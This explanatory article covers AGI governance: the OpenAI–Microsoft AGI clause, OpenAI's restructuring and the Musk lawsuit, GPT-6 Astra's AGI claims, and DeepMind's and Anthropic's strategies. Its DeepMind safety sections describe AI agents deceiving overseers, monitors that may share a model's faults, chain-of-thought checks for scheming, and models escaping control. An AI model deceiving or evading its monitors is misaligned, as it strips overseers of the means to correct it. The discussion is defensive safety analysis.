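OpenAI's charter does not say who decides when AGI has arrived. From 2019 to April 2026, that decision had financial consequences, because OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest outside investor and main supplier of computing, changed the two companies' rights once OpenAI reached AGI. These terms became known as the AGI clause.

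### The AGI clause

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through OpenAI's announcements and one leaked version.

| Agreement | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, but only once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology |
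| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and some exclusive rights, but keep a licence to models and products |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company. The nonprofit decided to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft and keep AGI, the technology it cared about most, out of the deal. Microsoft got early access to OpenAI's models, but a board it did not control could one day end that access. The only published test for AGI was the charter's definition, which is too vague for a court to apply with much confidence.

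Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published their 2023 agreement. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that it had redefined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that Microsoft also had to agree that OpenAI had met this test. The test gave Microsoft a good deal of protection, since its rights would last until OpenAI had something valuable enough to pay investors in full. OpenAI lost much of its freedom to end the arrangement by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The columnist Matt Levine had joked in 2023 that OpenAI would one day hand investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to benefiting humanity, and the profit test came close to making that a term of the contract.

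It was a poor test of intelligence. A narrow trading or advertising system might pass it, while a system that could do any office job might fail if competitors with similar models drove prices down. Because the test required only the ability to earn the money, the two companies would also have had to agree on a forecast.

The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and set up its own superintelligence team within weeks. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before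 a declaration, it had to stay within limits on computing power that were far above what leading models then used.

OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies and to release some open-weight models, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In return, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

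OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they dropped it two months later. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports that the deal removed it. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, but it can no longer end its payments early by reaching AGI.

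The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach the Azure contract. So the clause ended because of a dispute over sales, without the companies having to agree on whether AGI was close.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI signed the October 2025 agreement as part of a wider reorganisation. Its commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company through special rights to appoint and remove its directors.

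The Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation gave up its right to all profit above the caps that OpenAI had previously placed on investors' returns. That right would have been worth little if OpenAI did moderately well, but it might have been worth far more than a quarter of the company if AGI proved as profitable as OpenAI's founders imagined.

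The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions, including these:

- The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit.
- When its directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
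- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and only observes the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are stronger than anything in the charter because public officials can enforce them. Their main weakness is that almost the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves. The rule about ignoring shareholders also applies only to safety and security, so the directors can consider investors' returns when they decide how fast to expand or what to charge. Although the mission is about AGI, none of the Foundation's powers depends on anyone deciding that AGI has arrived.

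The Foundation has begun to give money away. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, says the Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, the effects of AI on jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the AI resilience work, which includes independent testing of AI models. The $1 billion is less than 1% of the original value of the Foundation's shares, but the Foundation has committed $25 billion in the longer term and must sell shares before it can spend their value.

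### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk wanted a court to undo the restructuring. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), he first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later. By then he ran a competitor, xAI.

Musk claimed that he had given the money to a charity that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned it into a business for their own benefit. He accused them of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He sought to have both men removed from their posts. Capital Brief reported that he also sought more than $180 billion in damages, though other reports put the figure at $134 billion.

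Brockman's private diary from 2017 was among the most damaging evidence for OpenAI. In it he worried that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. But OpenAI had emails from the same period in which Musk accepted that it would need a for-profit company and sought majority ownership and control. PBS reported that the other co-founders said Musk had known of the plans all along. This defence weakened the claim that the founders had deceived Musk and suggested that he could have sued much earlier.

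On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third.

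The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors ruled only on the time limits, not on the accusations themselves. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and, according to The Free Press Journal, said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. His chances looked poor because appeal courts usually defer to the trial court on questions of fact, such as when he knew enough to sue. Fortune (2026) also quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

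The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers described the lawsuit as an attempt to slow a competitor. That may well be true, but neither Musk's motives nor the verdict settles whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors. The verdict removed the threat of a court-ordered break-up and left the two attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission.

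### "Welcome to the AGI era"

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its leaders had spent more than a year playing down the term AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that by August he was saying the term was not useful. A few days before Astra's release, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age.

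At the launch press briefing, however, Brockman told reporters to decide for themselves whether GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there." Fried (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected.

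A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term because doing so no longer had any downside for OpenAI. The history of the clause supports this. Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel and put Microsoft's revenue share at stake. After April 2026, OpenAI's president could welcome people to the AGI era without changing anyone's rights.

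The definition of AGI was also loose. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", while Fortune described a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Neither matches the charter's wording.

### Testing Astra against the definitions

OpenAI had nothing to lose by making this claim, but the claim could still be true, and OpenAI published enough test results with Astra to check it. The verdicts below apply to the September 2026 model.

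| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Probably | An agreed list of tasks, with scores for skilled adults |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided, but the evidence leans against it | A meaning for "most" work and a comparison with people who do it |
| METR's definition | No | Expert-level results on projects that last months |
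| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | Nobel-level work across most fields, and weeks of independent work |
| Hassabis's Einstein test | Nobody can say | A similar model trained only on knowledge from before 1912 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Undecided | Scores in all ten of its domains |

Level 2 is the easiest to reach because it requires only median performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions on which specialists have scored about 70%. Astra also did well on tasks as different as computer-aided design and reading sheet music.

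The most useful comparison with people comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra can learn new tasks, an ability that Morris and colleagues require of an AGI.

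The result depends on the test setup, however. Astra scored 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and 62.7% on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard setup. It also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

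The charter's standard, that a system outperform people at most valuable work, is harder to apply. Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 40.9% of OpenAI's internal data science tasks. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so although Astra's scores look low for a system that meets the standard, skilled people might fail many of the same tasks. If manual work counts, Astra would also have to be better than people at nearly all office work, because it can't do jobs that need a body.

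Autonomy also counts against Astra. The research intern that OpenAI announced three days after the launch still needed human direction, so it fell well short of the months-long projects in METR's definition.

Astra fails Amodei's definition for the same reason. It might meet his Nobel standard in mathematics, but it scored only 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test. It may also lack the computer skills he requires, since it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that gives partial credit. OpenAI did not say how many copies of Astra it could run at once, but Astra falls short of the definition regardless of that number.

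Nobody can give Astra the Einstein test, since it learned about general relativity in training. The closest evidence of originality is its work on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. No model could have recalled this discovery from a textbook, but improving an existing result is less original than replacing the theory of gravity, as Einstein did.

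*A Definition of AGI* sets out a method that would at least produce a numerical score, but OpenAI's launch results don't include one. Long-term memory was one of GPT-5's weakest areas under that method. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in very long texts, and it can keep notes as it works in OpenAI's coding tool. Neither the test result nor the note-taking shows that Astra can build up knowledge over months as a person does in a new job.

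An expert quoted by Information Age did not believe Astra had reached AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a fair objection to Brockman's claim, since he never committed to a definition, but it does not hold for every definition. Amodei's and METR's definitions leave some borderline cases unclear, but they are clear enough to exclude Astra.

Researchers who have worked on general intelligence for decades disagree as well. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from skill and argues that AGI arrived when models mastered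 language. Astra easily meets his standard, but it would not be the first AGI because the chatbots of 2023 met it too.

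## Google DeepMind and general intelligence as a scientific programme

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, five years before OpenAI, and aimed to build AGI from the start. Hassabis told venture capitalists that the plan was to solve intelligence first and then "use it to solve everything else". He recalled that the pitch confused people but that the founders "really meant it" (McDowell, 2026).

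Hassabis has mostly meant science by "everything else". In a dialogue published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he traces his work to a wish to understand the world. He told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that one of the first things he wants to do with AGI is work on fundamental physics, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview.

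### The terms of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind had no product to sell and needed money and computing power, but its founders asked for conditions. These reportedly included an ethics board and a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, described a further contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement would put the ethics board, not Google's management, in control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

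The idea resembles the first version of OpenAI's AGI clause, which let a nonprofit board keep AGI from Microsoft. But Google owned DeepMind outright and never published the agreement or named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had any real power. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, apparently because they wanted stronger protection. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting that independence.

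The military condition seems to have lapsed in practice. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its public principles. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese article about a DeepMind ethicist, reports that Google has since agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, contrary to the terms of the sale. Without the text of those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding promise or the founders had already given it up.

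### From games to proteins

DeepMind began with games because a computer can easily play millions of them and the score shows whether a method works. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) tested one learning method on 49 Atari video games, using the same settings for every game but training a new network for each. The program received only the screen image and the score, and it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the games.

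In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In 2019 AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a video game in which players act in real time and cannot see the whole map. The later systems needed less human help or handled harder kinds of game, but all of them had an exact simulation to practise in and a clear winner, and most scientific problems have neither.

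Predicting the shapes of proteins was a problem unusually well suited to machine learning. Biologists had already determined many thousands of structures in the laboratory, which DeepMind could use as training data, and a regular blind contest measured the accuracy of predictions. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won that contest, with accuracy close to that of laboratory methods for many proteins. DeepMind released the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. For this work, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the biochemist David Baker.

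AlphaFold is the best evidence that DeepMind's research benefits science, but it is weaker evidence for the founding plan to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. AlphaFold is a narrow system, so its success shows that some scientific problems can be solved without general intelligence. The case for AGI is that a specialised system like AlphaFold takes years of expert work and depends on good data, while a general system might move from one problem to the next by itself.

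Turning predictions into medicines also takes time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs in 2021 with Hassabis as its head. 澎湃新闻 reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. Isomorphic says its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. That accuracy would help chemists choose candidate drugs, but only trials can show whether a drug works.

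### The merger with Google Brain and the turn to Gemini

For years Alphabet funded DeepMind like a patron, and in 2019 it waived about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed this relationship. ChatGPT used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017, and reached 100 million users within about two months. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, released the first Gemini models that December.

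The merger gave researchers access to more talent and computing power. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis says that scaling up models brings smaller gains than it once did but that the gains are still substantial, which makes that computing power valuable. With Gemini, the laboratory returned to the first step of its plan, since a model that can write, program and interpret images is much more general than AlphaGo or AlphaFold.

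Some later scientific work combines the two traditions. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The score serves the same purpose as winning and losing did in the games. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

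Google DeepMind's researchers lost some of their freedom to pursue basic research and share it openly. 虎嗅网 reports that the merger left much less room for pure research, and that Hassabis described the contest with OpenAI and Microsoft as wartime. He also admitted that he had hoped to develop AI by weighing each step more carefully, not in a commercial race. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. In 2024 the laboratory had published AlphaFold 3 without its code, which it released to academics six months later after scientists complained.

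Google DeepMind still publishes many papers, but it has the most reason to delay those most useful to rivals. The transformer paper would probably have been one of them. A count of papers would therefore understate the loss from these delays.

### The 2025 plan for technical safety

In April 2025 the laboratory published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its fullest account of how it might make AGI safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concentrate on harms serious enough to affect humanity as a whole, and they divide the risks by cause. They plan for a system at level 4 of the "Levels of AGI" grid, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and think one could plausibly exist by 2030.

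| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person directs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes | A criminal gets help with a cyberattack |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | An AI agent deceives the people who oversee it |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
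| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any single one would not prevent it | Competing companies each hand over more control than any of them wants |

Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They think developers can reduce mistakes with ordinary engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, while structural risks need new institutions or rules as well as technical work.

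Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. If so, a developer that leaves out structural risks could align each model fairly well and still miss dangers that arise from how the models interact.

The plan rests on five assumptions about how AGI will arrive:

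- Developers will keep using broadly the current approach, with more computing, more data and better algorithms.
- AI progress will not stop at the level of the most capable people.
- Nobody knows how long AGI will take, so the safety plan must work even if it comes soon.
- AI that automates research could speed up further AI progress.
- Capabilities will grow roughly in step with the computing and research effort that go into them, without large sudden jumps.

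The last assumption supports much of the strategy, because it means researchers can test defences on today's models and improve them before more dangerous models appear. But progress that is steady relative to research effort can still be very fast in calendar time. If AI systems do most of the research, a company could fit years' worth of effort into a few months, leaving people little time to correct a failed defence. Shah and colleagues recognise this possibility and therefore favour methods that developers can adopt quickly.

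To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind wants developers to find out which models have dangerous abilities and keep those abilities from people who would abuse them. Developers would do this by training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, limiting access and protecting the trained parameters from theft.

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does what its developers intend. Because people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, AI systems would help them, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. The aim of this "amplified oversight" is feedback as good as a person could give if they fully understood the model's reasons. Developers would then train the model on a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail, so that it also behaves well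 in unfamiliar ones.

The second line of defence is there in case the training has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee who might be working against the company, limits what it can access, and monitors its actions. Other AI systems can check most of its work and pass suspicious cases to people. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, would strengthen both lines.

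Two lines of defence make sense because a model with a different, hidden goal could pass every training test. The lines are not fully independent, though. A monitor that is a similar model with similar training may share the fault it should catch, and a weaker monitor may not be able to interpret the behaviour it checks. Shah and colleagues call for research on these problems and do not claim to have solved them.

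In *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*, TechCrunch (2025) quoted Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, who thought AGI was too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. The choice of level 4 partly answers her because it sets a standard of performance, but the lack of a list of tasks remains a problem. TechCrunch also reported that the paper described OpenAI as too optimistic about automating alignment research. DeepMind's own plan relies on AI helpers too, so the two companies disagree about how much of the work people can hand over to AI.

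### The Frontier Safety Framework and a late report

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, turns part of this strategy into company rules. Its third version, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. These levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A more exploratory part of the framework deals with models that might use their reasoning to get around human control.

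The laboratory tests models regularly and sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that it has time to prepare. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case before public release, which internal governance bodies review. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels in AI research, because such models could speed up AI development or escape control even if they are never released.

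A model reaches one of the critical levels for AI research if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. This is easier to picture than "AGI", but it still leaves judgements to the company, as OpenAI's framework does. Google also warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

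The sharpest dispute over Google's safety promises was about reporting. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 it promised to be transparent about its risk assessments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller technical report in late April.

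In August 2025 Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, organised the letter. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Earlier that year, it had explained the missing model card by calling the March version "experimental".

The critics had the better argument on timing. The public could already use the model and so bore any risks, and the "experimental" label would let a company postpone its report whenever it liked. But the Seoul commitments set no exact deadline, and Google did publish its results. The delay was serious, but it was weaker evidence of a formal breach than the letter implied. In November 2025 Google published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under the framework, which gave outsiders more to examine.

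### The reorganisation of 2026 and the DeepMind Institute

On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told Google DeepMind's staff about changes to its leadership, and the company published the news in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as the laboratory's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president, oversees Gemini and reports to Pichai.

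*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the move as the formal end of a gradual shift away from daily management. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close, and he planned to spend more time on AGI strategy, science and Isomorphic Labs. The change came during a difficult period for Google. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch target, Jumper had left for Anthropic, and Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news. Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models that autumn.

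Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start Discovery Loop. According to Nolan, Dean said that a team outside a public company is freer to make choices that do not serve the company's financial interests. His explanation is consistent with the complaint that commercial pressure had narrowed research at Google, although Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

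The main effect on AGI strategy is to separate thinking about AGI from building Gemini. Hassabis may gain time and independence, but he has given up direct control over the models. Google has not said publicly whether its chair could stop a training run or release that Kavukcuoglu and Pichai supported.

The DeepMind Institute, launched in September, gives him and Legg, its managing editor, another way to influence the debate. Its early essays include a comparison of eleven economic policies for a world with AGI and an argument by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan for keeping AI reasoning readable. According to the institute's summary, Shah and Dragan believe people can check a model's chain of thought for scheming and deception. The second line of defence in the 2025 plan depends partly on such checks, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thought were becoming less reliable.

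The launch essay also names loss of control over self-improving systems as a possible danger. Constantin reports that around the same time, Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls. He also called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow releases of frontier models "worth considering". Legg does not set Google's release schedule, so his remarks do not commit the company to slowing down.

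### Hassabis's shortening forecasts

Hassabis has brought his forecast for AGI forward several times. The March 2025 figure comes from CNBC, the July 2026 one from his own essay and the others from 澎湃新闻.

| Date | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | About 2029 to 2031 |
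| July 2026 | "probably only a few short years away" | No range |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

Over the nineteen months after March 2025, the passage of time alone would have shortened his original forecast to roughly three and a half to eight and a half years. His new range is much shorter than that, so he has also changed his mind, mainly by dropping the later dates.

His reasons for these forecasts are less clear than the forecasts themselves. In April 2026 he called computing power the biggest bottleneck. 澎湃新闻 links the October forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, but success at designing drugs is weak evidence about general intelligence, as AlphaFold showed. He also expects AGI to have original ideas, and if that requires a breakthrough, more computing power may not produce it by the time he forecasts.

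### Urgent action in July, a warning against regulation in October

Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that "urgent action is needed" on risks that may arise as AGI approaches. He thought companies and countries were in a race where progress was outpacing their understanding of the technology. He proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and the US government oversees.

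The body would work in stages:

1. Its experts set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Weaker models, for example from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. Frontier developers voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States, including open-weight and foreign models.
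4. If the danger is serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

The tests would change perhaps every three months at first. Developers would help design them, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model just to pass. Industry funding would pay for good staff and computing, but it would make the body depend on the companies it judged. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, which would reduce that problem, and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

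In October he sounded much more cautious about regulation. He told The Wall Street Journal that rushing to legislate before people properly understand a technology will almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong rules are worse than none. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, quotes him as opposing attempts to regulate technology now, when its own developers do not yet fully understand it.

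The two positions are compatible. Someone who fears bad laws could support the July plan because it starts with voluntary tests and makes them compulsory only once they work. The tests could also change much faster than a statute. On this reading, Hassabis wants governments to develop ways to understand frontier models before they write detailed rules.

The timing is harder to reconcile. In July he wanted the body running within months and thought legal force "could quickly follow", but he also said that understanding was falling behind. If lawmakers must wait until they understand the technology well, and AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, they may have no binding rules before it does. To resolve this, he would need to specify how much understanding lawmakers need before they act.

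Waiting also doesn't guarantee that governments will leave AI alone. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, with no established procedure for releasing them. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call" and showed the need for a more systematic approach. The episode supports his July plan but undercuts his October remark, because governments that don't adopt imperfect rules may improvise orders instead.

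The tests he proposes for the 30 days before release would also come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use, like those behind OpenAI's two pauses. Google DeepMind's framework partly addresses this by requiring safety reviews for some large-scale internal uses, but the July plan would give the standards body no clear duty to check them.

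## Anthropic's case for building a technology it calls dangerous

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI", almost the same wording as on its company page. Dario Amodei's essays are more specific. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, the economy and democracy if things go well. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027.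 Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes another passage, in which Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next by itself.

Those are forecasts rather than plans, but Anthropic's business depends on them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a line-by-line reading of the company's share filing, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with that plan is trying to build powerful AI, so Anthropic belongs among the developers of AGI even though it avoids the term.

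### The argument for taking part

Amodei starts from the claim that nobody has fixed the level of risk in advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a set chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build and govern the technology. His case and the company's 2023 statement together amount to roughly this argument:

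1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. To make such systems safe, researchers need to study the most capable models that exist.
3. Those models are so expensive that their developer has to sell them, or find investors who expect it to.
4. A careful company at the frontier can show that safety and commercial success are compatible, and so raise standards everywhere.

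Amodei's own test is whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

Rivals could probably carry on without Anthropic. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so one company's withdrawal might not delay powerful AI by much. But Anthropic also affects how fast the others move, and he admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The designer Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic* that the 2023 statement did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, its date is still uncertain, and Amodei himself now argues that extra time for safety work is valuable.

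Safety researchers have good reason to study frontier models, because some problems do not exist in weaker ones. For example, only a model that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. But researchers can study a model without building it. METR evaluates models from several developers, and Anthropic itself has begun to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. If outside evaluators can do serious work, safety researchers need access to frontier models more than they need another company to build them. Anthropic could answer that outsiders get such access only when a developer is willing to give it.

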